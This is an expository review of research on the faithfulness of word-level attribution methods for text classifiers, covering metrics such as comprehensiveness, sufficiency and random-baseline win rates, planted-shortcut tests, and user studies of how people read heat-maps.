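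Asking the model for scores also changes how it classifies. Accuracy was 92% when the model gave no explanation, 88% when it gave the label before the scores, and 85% when it gave the scores first. The test used 100 sentences, so these gaps amount to only a few reviews, but the scores explain the model's behavior under that particular prompt. Huang and colleagues therefore ran leave-one-out and LIME with the same prompt as the self-reports.

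*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) covers three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on two classification tasks. The parts of the text that the models identified as important correlated highly with human judgements but did not always accurately reflect how the models made their decisions. In the terms used for heat-maps, these explanations were plausible but not reliably faithful. Both studies used models much weaker than the best ones of 2026, so newer models may do better or worse.

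Asking for counterfactuals, which are edited texts that should change the model's answer, worked better in the 2024 study. Anyone can check one by giving the edited review to the model in a fresh prompt. If changing "7/10" to "4/10" reverses the label, the rating mattered to that prediction, regardless of the model's stated reasons. If the label stays the same, the explanation was wrong. Some counterfactuals in the study failed, so each one needs this check.

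## Tests of whether the scores are faithful

Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model once more. A heat-map doesn't provide a prediction that definite, so researchers first have to decide what would follow if the scores were faithful, and then test for it. Most remove the top-scored words and measure how far the predicted probability falls. Others plant a token that the model has to rely on, train a model on data with nothing to learn, or compare the scores from two versions of one model.

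### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out the two measures that most later studies use. ERASER is a benchmark of seven language tasks, one of which is the sentiment of film reviews. Let *m* be the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text *x*, and let *r* be the top-scored words. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

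sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.95 of being positive. Without the top-scored fifth of its words the probability is 0.60, and with only that fifth it is 0.90. Comprehensiveness is then 0.35 and sufficiency 0.05. Faithful scores should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (Sufficiency can be negative, if the top words alone make the model more confident than the whole review did.)

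The two measures detect different mistakes. If the praise in a review and its "9/10" are each enough for a positive prediction, highlighting only "9/10" gives good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because the praise still supports the prediction after the rating is removed.

Both measures are somewhat circular, because they rely on the model's output for text with words removed, the same output that critics of leave-one-out distrust. If a classifier loses confidence whenever words are missing, comprehensiveness will be high whichever words are removed. Both measures also favour methods that score words by removing them. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and didn't claim to have found the best measures.

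Small changes to the measures can change the conclusion. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested five attribution methods on 15 tasks in five languages. They divided each result by the result for random scores, so 1 means no better than random. Comprehensiveness averaged 1.51 for a French RoBERTa and 1.06 for a multilingual model. With a soft version of the measure, like the one in the Grad-ELLM tests, both models averaged 1.10.

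On the Chinese and Hindi tasks, the soft measures averaged between 0.98 and 1.04, so by that standard the attribution methods were about as good as random scores. Results also depend on how many tokens the test keeps. The sufficiency gap between a Spanish and a multilingual model was 0.236 with the top 10% of tokens and 0.027 with the top half. Zhao and Aletras suspect that differences between tokenizers cause part of this.

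### Random words as a yardstick

A comprehensiveness of 0.35 means little without knowing what randomly chosen words would have scored. *ICE* makes that comparison the core of the test. It keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, alters the others, and calculates how much of the prediction survives:

share kept = [*s*(altered text) − *s*(empty text)] / [*s*(full text) − *s*(empty text)]

Here *s* is the model's score for its prediction. For a prompted model, the empty text is the instruction without a review. The test repeats this with 50 random sets of tokens, each the same size as the set of top-scored tokens. The win rate is the percentage of these random sets that the top-scored tokens beat, and it would be 50% by chance.

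Basu and Chakraborty either delete the remaining tokens or replace them with random tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that would give away a label. Replacement, called infilling, keeps the text at its original length. They illustrate the calculation with "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. The empty text scores 0.50, and attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive".

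| | Deletion | Infilling |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Share kept | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

Most random pairs keep a smaller share than 0.39. The paper labels this result "weakly faithful", although any win rate above 60% counts as faithful by its own cut-offs.

The *p*-value is the number of random sets that do at least as well as the top words, plus one, divided by 51. Four sets do so under deletion and 16 under infilling, which gives *p*-values of 0.10 and 0.33. Because a single sentence is weak evidence, Basu and Chakraborty average the win rate over 500 texts per dataset.

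They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, including SST-2 and IMDB. These are the win rates for attention on the film reviews:

| Model | SST-2, deletion | SST-2, infilling | IMDB, deletion | IMDB, infilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% | 44.0% | 38.3% |
| LFM2 | 45.4% | 45.5% | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2% | 52.7% | 71.3% | 91.8% |
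| Llama 3.1 | 53.2% | 51.5% | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4% | 59.6% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| Mistral | 57.5% | 56.1% | 83.8% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek | 62.2% | 53.9% | 84.6% | 80.5% |

On SST-2, attention is often barely better than chance. On IMDB it does very well for some models and badly for others. For Llama 3.1 on IMDB, replacing deletion with infilling moves attention 23 points, from near chance to a clear success. The study's largest gap between the two methods is 44 points, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention in Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% on that task under deletion and 42.6% under infilling.

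Basu and Chakraborty also tested gradients, for a total of 56 combinations of model, task and method. Under deletion, 18 of them had win rates below 50%, and they call these explanations worse than random. Fourteen of the 18 involve gradients. But nine of the 18 have win rates between 45% and 50%, which are hard to distinguish from chance, because the closest published confidence interval, for a win rate of 34.2%, extends 5.5 points either way. The other nine are more worrying, with win rates as low as 29.5%. Gradients sometimes gave the top score to a word like "a" and ignored the adjectives that expressed the opinion.

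The comparison with random words corrects only for damage that both sets share. If a method tends to pick neighbouring words, the words it keeps will look more like normal text than a scattered random set does. The method could then score better for that reason alone.

The choice of operations is also unsettled. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced tokens with [UNK] or [PAD] in GPT-2 on SST-2, attention's win rate fell from 59.8% to about 13%. They left these operations out of the main experiments because masking gives degenerate outputs in generative models. That is probably right, but it means that a judgement made beforehand about which operations are acceptable can determine the result.

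They recommend reporting results from at least two operations and treating any difference between them as uncertainty. They support this with cases whose outcome they treat as known, where both operations agreed. But these cases provide no independent answer to check the test against. The examples of failure are sentences where the method highlighted "a" or "uses", which looks wrong to a reader, and the examples of success are settings with high win rates.

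### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can create such an answer by controlling what the model learns. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* describes a procedure for this:

1. Invent tokens that don't occur in the dataset, such as #0 and #1, and a rule by which they determine the label.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and relabel the copies according to the rule. Adding them makes the training data 20% larger.
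3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Run both models on a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
5. Score the tokens and check whether the planted ones come out on top.

Step 4 shows that the model uses the shortcut. Models trained on the enlarged data were at least 99.7% accurate on these texts, while models trained on the original data were correct half the time. The rest of the text therefore didn't reveal the label, so the successful models must have relied on the planted tokens.

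The experiments used three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: #0 means one class and #1 means the other.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 determine the class only if a third planted token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the class depends on which comes first.

The last two resemble the ratings in IMDB reviews, where a "7" means little without the "10" after it. To stop the model from relying on only one token of a pair, the researchers also added single planted tokens to ordinary training texts without changing the labels.

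The table gives precision on SST-2. When a single token is planted, precision is how often that token has the highest score. For the two-token shortcuts, it is the share of the two highest-scoring tokens that were planted.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
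| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK] (BERT) or [UNK] (LSTM) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples with [UNK] | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The gradient norm is nearly perfect on BERT, where gradient times input does badly. On the LSTM, both methods find a single token easily, but gradient times input is clearly better at finding pairs. The norm's precision of about 0.5 on pairs suggests that it usually finds one of the two tokens and misses the other. The order reverses for the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB, where gradient times input found 0.35 of the shortcut in the LSTM and the norm found 0.50. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that BERT's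 residual connections, which carry information past each layer, make its gradients less noisy.

Gradient times input probably fails on BERT because it gets the sign wrong. In SST-2's sentences of about 20 tokens, it ranks the single planted token 17th on average. Since the token ranks first in 29% of the texts, its average rank in the rest must be about 24th, which is at or near the bottom once the tokenizer has split some words. Such a low rank implies a strongly negative score, so the method evidently picks out the token but often treats it as evidence against the class it determines. A norm has no sign, which may explain much of its advantage.

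The choice of neutral input, or baseline, for integrated gradients also matters here. For BERT on SST-2, integrated gradients with a [PAD] baseline had a precision of 0.79 on the single token, better than with [MASK], but only 0.14 on the ordered pair. Using 1,000 points along the path instead of 100 made almost no difference.

All these figures come from a single training run, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. On BERT, the advantage of the norm over gradient times input is much larger and appears in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

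A planted shortcut tests whether a method can find a token that decides the prediction by itself or with one partner, which a developer looking for shortcuts needs to know. But the evidence in an ordinary review comes from many words, some of which count against the prediction, so a method can find #0 every time and still rank "slow" and "moving" in the wrong order.

### Models with nothing to learn

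In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained models on data that contains no pattern. They made three datasets in which each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens with a random label. The first mixed the word "table", the word "the" and full stops. The second used only full stops and commas, and the third used different punctuation marks, each appearing once per text. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer and slightly larger relative, with ten random seeds on each dataset. As expected, the models did no better than chance.

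They then recorded the position of the highest-scored token in 1,000 test texts. If neither the attribution method nor the model is biased toward particular positions, each position should have the highest score equally often. The table gives the distance between the actual distribution and an even one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the same position always had the highest score, the distance would be about 0.92.

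| Method | Words and full stops, BERT | Words and full stops, ModernBERT | Full stops and commas, BERT | Full stops and commas, ModernBERT | Punctuation marks, BERT | Punctuation marks, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
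| Average of six methods | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Plain gradients had the strongest position bias in five of the six columns. With full stops and commas, they strongly favoured the first token in ModernBERT. BERT's scores tended to favour the end of the text.

Kamp and colleagues measured token bias, a preference for particular tokens, in the same way. ModernBERT, the newer model, had almost no position bias on the punctuation marks, but its plain gradients had a token bias of 0.56, compared with 0.34 for BERT. Averaged over the six methods, ModernBERT had a stronger token bias than BERT on all three datasets, but its position bias was weaker on two of them and the same on the third.

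The cause of these preferences is less clear. Even when labels are random and no position helps to predict them, a network can respond more strongly to its first token because of its pre-training or its starting weights. A gradient that reflects this is faithful. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their measure combines the bias of the model with that of the method. They argue that at least some of the bias comes from the methods, since six methods applied to the same model give different distributions. But a gradient and a deletion measure different things, so their results could differ without either being wrong.

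Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't answer the question. Both were close to zero on the punctuation marks for every method, because these models' outputs hardly change whichever tokens are missing. A sufficiency of zero normally counts as excellent, but here it shows only that there was nothing to explain. It also means the top token may have scored only slightly higher than the others.

Kamp and colleagues therefore added a task that models can learn: detecting whether a text describes a cause and its effect. Each text joined three sentences that were either all causal or all non-causal, and the dataset contained every order of the three. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98. If position makes no difference, the highest-scored token should be in the first, second and third sentence equally often. In BERT, it was in the last sentence slightly too often, especially in non-causal texts.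 In ModernBERT, the distance from an even distribution was between 0.01 and 0.03 for non-causal texts. For causal texts, it ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with Partition SHAP.

These distances aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because there are three positions instead of 20. Still, the biases look modest when the model has evidence to rely on. They are most likely to mislead when the evidence is weak, as in a bland review that the classifier can barely label as positive or negative. Someone who suspects a position bias can reorder the sentences of a review and check whether the highlights stay on the same words.

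### Two versions of one model

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compares the scores within two pairs of classifiers, as in the tests of sentence scores. In the first pair, both classifiers were trained, but from different starting weights. In the second, one was trained and the other had random weights above the encoder. The study used four pretrained encoders, including BERT, and four datasets, including SST-2 and IMDB. The classifiers in the first pair agreed on the vast majority of predictions.

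For each text, they compared the top quarter of the tokens in two versions, dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either. Sharing four of the top five tokens, for instance, gives 67%. Two random lists would overlap by about 14%. These are averages over all encoders and datasets:

| Method | Overlap with the second trained version | Overlap with the random version |
|---|---|---|
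| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two models with the same predictions needn't have the same explanations. If a review contains both "moving" and "7/10", one model may rely on the praise and the other on the rating, and faithful scores would then differ. The study assumes the explanations should match and so treats the first column as a failure, though the researchers mention this kind of redundancy as a possible cause of the mismatch. An overlap of 68% also isn't especially low for a top quarter.

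Comparing the columns is more informative. For plain gradients, a trained classifier's highlights resembled those of a version with random upper layers as much as those of another trained classifier. Such highlights reveal little about what the upper layers learned. But some resemblance is natural, because the random version has the same encoder as the first classifier and gradients for both pass through it. The result would be stronger if the encoder had been random too. Only Kernel SHAP clearly showed the expected pattern in most combinations of encoder and dataset (15 of 16). The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB, where the overlap was 50% with the second trained version and 85% with the random one.

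In another test, the researchers replaced tokens with the unknown token, starting with the highest-scored, until the predicted class changed. Every method needed fewer replacements than a random order did, even on the versions with random upper layers. The researchers count this as a second failure, but it seems more like a success, because faithful scores should identify the tokens that affect a network's output even when some of its layers are random. The result does show that passing a removal test is no evidence that the highlighted words reflect anything the classifier learned about sentiment.

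### Why the rankings disagree

In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons, covering three architectures and three tasks, two of them sentiment classification. They measured faithfulness by masking tokens in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-scored, and recording how much performance dropped at each step. They also assessed several other properties, including whether the model's confidence can be predicted from the scores and whether texts that produce similar activity inside the network get similar scores. Gradient-based methods did best overall.

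This overall result doesn't establish that gradients are the most faithful, because some of the other properties don't measure faithfulness. Even the masking test differs from comprehensiveness, since it measures performance on the correct labels rather than changes in the model's own predictions. If a classifier wrongly calls a review negative because of the word "bonehead", masking that word may correct the mistake. Performance then rises, which counts against the attribution method even though it identified the cause of the prediction.

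Later studies rank the methods in almost every possible order. All the results in this table are for BERT:

| Test | Data | Methods, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on one planted token | SST-2 | Gradient norm 0.99, LIME 0.98, integrated gradients with [MASK] 0.71 |
| Tokens replaced before the class changes | SST-2 | Kernel SHAP 22%, integrated gradients 38%, gradient norm 50% |
| Sufficiency in *ICE* (higher is better) | SST-2 | LIME 0.62, integrated gradients 0.49, attention 0.40, gradient 0.39 |
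| Sufficiency in *ICE* (higher is better) | IMDB | Gradient 0.52, attention 0.39, LIME 0.18, integrated gradients 0.15 |

The first two rows use the same dataset but place the gradient norm at opposite ends of the ranking. Kernel SHAP has an advantage in the second row because, like that test, it works by replacing tokens. The tests also measure different things. A planted token decides the prediction, and the output is very sensitive to it. Changing the class of an ordinary review requires finding several words that support the same class, and a norm can't distinguish those from words that oppose it.

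The last two rows use the same test, but the order of the methods is reversed. IMDB reviews are much longer than SST-2 sentences, so the top 20% is several dozen tokens instead of about four. LIME also has to estimate scores for far more words in a long review, and these scores become noisier unless the number of samples grows.

The significance tests behind those rows are hard to interpret. On SST-2, LIME beat random words significantly in 11.4% of texts, and the other three methods did so in 0%. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/101. If the correction for multiple tests covers all 500 texts, as the paper's description suggests, no text can count as significant unless at least 50 reach that minimum. In that case, a method that truly beat random words in 9% of the texts would be reported as beating them in none.

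With a prompted model, even the wording of the prompt can reverse the ranking of attribution methods. For GPT-2 on SST-2, attention's win rate was 10.7 points higher than gradients' with one prompt and 11.8 points lower with another. GPT-2 classified only 52% and 59% of the sentences correctly with these prompts, so the ranking may well be more stable for a more capable model.

Some disagreements come from details that papers treat as minor. According to *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, an earlier study found single planted tokens in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time because it averaged the gradient's dimensions instead of taking a norm. Experiments that replaced tokens until the class changed largely agree, since multiplying by the input was much worse than taking the norm in most cases. With integrated gradients, though, taking a norm loses completeness, so a user may have to choose between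 scores that sum to the change in the model's output and scores that find the right words.

A ranking from one of these studies is therefore a poor guide to a different classifier. A small test that matches the purpose is safer. A developer looking for shortcuts can plant one in a copy of the training data, retrain the model and check which method detects it. An auditor who can't retrain the model can still compare the effect of removing the top-scored words with that of removing random ones, using more than one way of removing them.

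## How people read highlighted words

Even faithful scores can mislead if the display distorts them or readers misinterpret it. Heat map designers have to decide how to scale the scores, how to show their sign and whether to leave out the small ones.

### From scores to colours

In a common scheme, white stands for 0, fully saturated red for 1, and paler reds for the values in between. Raw scores seldom run neatly from 0 to 1, so the software first divides them by a maximum. The choice of maximum matters, as in this example with two reviews:

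| Word | Raw score | Divided by the largest score in its own review | Divided by the largest score in either review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "moving" (first review) | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "slow" (first review) | −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| "fine" (second review) | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| "plot" (second review) | −0.1 | −0.50 | −0.05 |

If the software scales each review separately, "fine" is as red as "moving", although its score is a tenth as large. A shared scale preserves the difference but leaves the review containing "fine" almost white. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) divided all their SHAP values by the largest, 0.405, to use the full range of colours. Someone who sees only the colours can't tell whether the darkest red stands for 0.405 or 4.05.

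A display with one colour can't show whether a word's score is positive or negative. Suppose "slow" counts against a positive prediction. If the display uses absolute values, "slow" looks like strong support for that prediction. If it sets negative scores to zero, "slow" looks irrelevant.

A cut-off makes the display easier to read, but it can make words with similar scores look different. With a top-20% rule, a 20-word sentence has four highlighted words, and the fifth-ranked word may have scored almost as high as the fourth. The rule also highlights four words even when none of them mattered much. It also hides small scores that add up. In a longer text, thirty words with scores of 0.05 each contribute 1.5 in total, which equals the amount "slow" subtracts.

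### The same colour on different words

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read equally coloured words as equally important. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 short sentences from English reviews, presented as inputs to a sentiment classifier. The words had red backgrounds whose saturation was randomised separately for each participant. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

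Because the colours were random, "great" was no more likely to be dark red than "the". If people rated one kind of word higher than another in the same colour, the difference had to come from how they read the display. A statistical model estimated the effect of each property of a word or sentence while accounting for the others.

Colour had by far the largest effect on how important people rated a word. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may be because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words in longer sentences seemed less important, perhaps because people who see more colours expect a wider range and save their highest ratings. Strongly positive or negative words seemed more important than nearly neutral ones, and a word seemed less important when other words in the sentence were darker. Ratings also rose gradually over the session.

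Some participants explained their ratings in comments. One gave a red full stop only a 3 because they saw no reason it would matter. This is a problem for anyone using heat-maps to find shortcuts, because they need to notice unexpected tokens. Others treated a very pale colour as no colour, so readers may apply a cut-off even when the software doesn't.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 participants and a fact-checking task, and again found effects of word length, sentence length and drift. In a third experiment, 60 new participants saw integrated-gradients scores from a real sentiment model. Word length still affected the ratings, but sentence length and sentiment strength had no significant effect. The word-length bias is therefore the best supported. The evidence on sentiment strength comes from one experiment with random colours, but the effect may be harder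 to detect with real scores, which already tend to be high for sentiment words.

### Corrected colours and bar charts

The third experiment also tested two remedies. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bar charts.

The correction uses the statistical model from the first experiment to predict which words people will overrate or underrate. It then lightens the overrated words and darkens the underrated ones in small steps. In the bar charts, every word has a bar of the same width, separate from the text, inside a frame that marks 0 and 1.

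| Display | Effect of word length | Drift over the session |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colours | Present | Upward |
| Corrected colours | Replaced by a different distortion | Removed |
| Bar charts | Removed | Still present, but downward |

The bar chart result is convincing because a long word no longer gets a larger coloured area. The result for corrected colours is weaker because the drift with ordinary colours wasn't statistically significant in this experiment. Neither remedy removed most of the other biases. People shown bars still judged words relative to each other, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' fixed frame to prevent this.

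Both remedies also have drawbacks. After correction, two words with the same score can have different colours, so readers can no longer use a legend to convert colours into scores. Bars can be tiring to read. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) tested ways of showing attention weights on medical documents, and bar length had the highest ratings for effort and frustration. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) notes that bars convey size accurately but are hard to interpret without reference points. Some designers accept the bias. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) describes a tool that shades important words yellow without correcting for their length.

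### "New" and "York"

People who use word scores as explanations also assume that readers judge each word separately. Jacovi and colleagues tested this with a similar rating task on 150 Wikipedia sentences, which they presented as inputs to a fact-checking model. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP values.

One of the study's examples is "headquartered in New York since its IPO", where "New" and "York" form a phrase and "since" is next to "York" but outside the phrase. When the colours were random, a moderately coloured word seemed more important if its left neighbour was darker and belonged to the same phrase, so a dark "New" would make "York" seem more important. A darker neighbour from outside the phrase, such as "since", made the word seem less important.

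The table gives the approximate range of the estimates for each kind of neighbour, on the continuous scale that the statistical model uses internally, not the 1-to-7 scale. The F statistic measures the strength of the evidence for an effect.

| Neighbour | Range of estimates | F | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase ("New" for "York") | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.038 |
| Left, different phrase | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.002 |
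| Right, same phrase ("York" for "New") | 0 | 0.00 | 0.578 |
| Right, different phrase ("since" for "York") | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.049 |

Raising a word's own saturation from 0.25 to 0.75 increased its rating by roughly 5 to 6.5 on the same internal scale (the F statistic for the word's own colour was 581). A neighbouring word can shift perceived importance somewhat, but it doesn't override the word's own colour.

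The evidence for the "New York" effect is fairly weak. With four tests, a *p*-value of 0.038 would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. However, Jacovi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they defined phrases in other ways, and they also found significant differences between left and right neighbours.

With SHAP values, only right neighbours from the same phrase had a significant effect. They made pale words seem more important and moderately coloured words seem less important. The researchers suspect the cause is that the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other. Neighbours probably affect how people read a heat-map, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict for a particular display. Giving "New York" or "not bad" a single score would at least prevent the effect within the phrase.

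### Agreement with human highlights

Researchers commonly test plausibility by asking people which words justify a label and comparing their answers with the top-scored words. They can measure the overlap by dividing the number of words that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one, as they do when comparing the top tokens of two classifiers.

Aghababaei and colleagues made a similar comparison for their model of agency. Expert readers highlighted the parts of each text that carried its call to action, and these parts contained more than 40% of the words the model scored as most agentic. But the researchers had first "polished" the scores to make them more readable, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the raw output.

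*ICE* found no statistically significant correlation between overlap and faithfulness on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which people have marked the words that explain whether one sentence follows from the other. It measured faithfulness on each text by the win rate, the share of random word sets that the top-scored words beat. The tests covered attention and gradients in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, with 351 to 493 texts for each pairing of method and model. All six correlations were between −0.02 and 0.04.

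Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that they can't rule out small correlations. Their samples gave them about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more. But a correlation of 0.14 would mean overlap accounted for only about 2% of the variation in win rates, too little to make overlap a useful substitute for a faithfulness test.

The result has other limits. Noise in either measure would push the correlation towards zero, and a win rate based on 50 random sets is noisy for a single text. GPT-2 also answered only 31% to 34% of e-SNLI questions correctly in the paper's prompt tests, about the same as random guessing among three labels. There is little reason to expect a model that can't do the task to rely on the words people consider relevant. The results for the other two models are more informative, but they still come from only one task, which isn't sentiment classification.

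### Do highlights help people predict a classifier?

Another way to evaluate highlights is to check whether they help people predict the model's output, a property called simulatability. The test needs texts where the model makes enough mistakes. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants labelled texts without an explanation, then predicted the model's output with one. The researchers chose texts where every method was 80% to 90% accurate, so a participant could ignore the explanation, give the correct label, and still match the model most of the time.

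Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, avoided this problem in their teaching examples by using a sentiment classifier that added up positive and negative word values from a dictionary. It rated "There are better restaurants..." as positive, for example. The 200 participants each studied 20 short restaurant reviews with the classifier's decisions, half of which were wrong, and then predicted its decisions on new sentences. The word values were the classifier's actual rule, so poor results couldn't be due to unfaithful scores.

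Neither heat-maps nor bar charts significantly changed how often people predicted the output correctly. But people who saw heat-maps found the system more predictable than those who saw bar charts did, even though both displays contained the same information. The heat-map group also trusted the system less than people who saw bar charts or no explanation. Across all participants, the correlation between how predictable the system seemed and how well they predicted it was only 0.05. A non-linear model that accounted for trust and other factors found a moderate link.

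This experiment probably underestimates how much highlights can help. Both displays showed absolute values, so participants could see that "better" mattered but not that the classifier counted it as positive. The sign is essential for a classifier that adds positive and negative values. Each main condition also had only 25 participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

People may also prefer explanations that give less information about the model. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare word highlights with written explanations of why a system classified a product review as fake or genuine. The highlights came from layer-wise relevance propagation, and a language model wrote the text. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (text much better), average ratings ranged from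 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. Participants often found the highlights arbitrary.

The written explanations had an advantage that has little to do with faithfulness. The prompt told the language model to judge the review itself and give reasons based on cues that people use, such as exaggerated praise. A second prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". Naveed and colleagues didn't test whether the reasons matched the classifier's or whether participants made better decisions. They also note that highlights suit sentiment analysis better than fake-review detection, because genuine and fake reviews often use the same words.

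These experiments measured prediction or preference, so they don't show whether highlights help people find and correct a classifier's mistakes. Seeing "7/10" highlighted in a heat-map may help a developer even if the highlights don't help a crowdworker predict the next label.

Researchers sometimes replace the human participants with another model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's outputs, with and without the top-scored words, and uses the difference in accuracy to measure how much the explanation helps. This is much cheaper than a user study, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the predicting model can bypass the explanation. It can often work out the likely label from the text alone, so accurate predictions don't show that the highlights helped.
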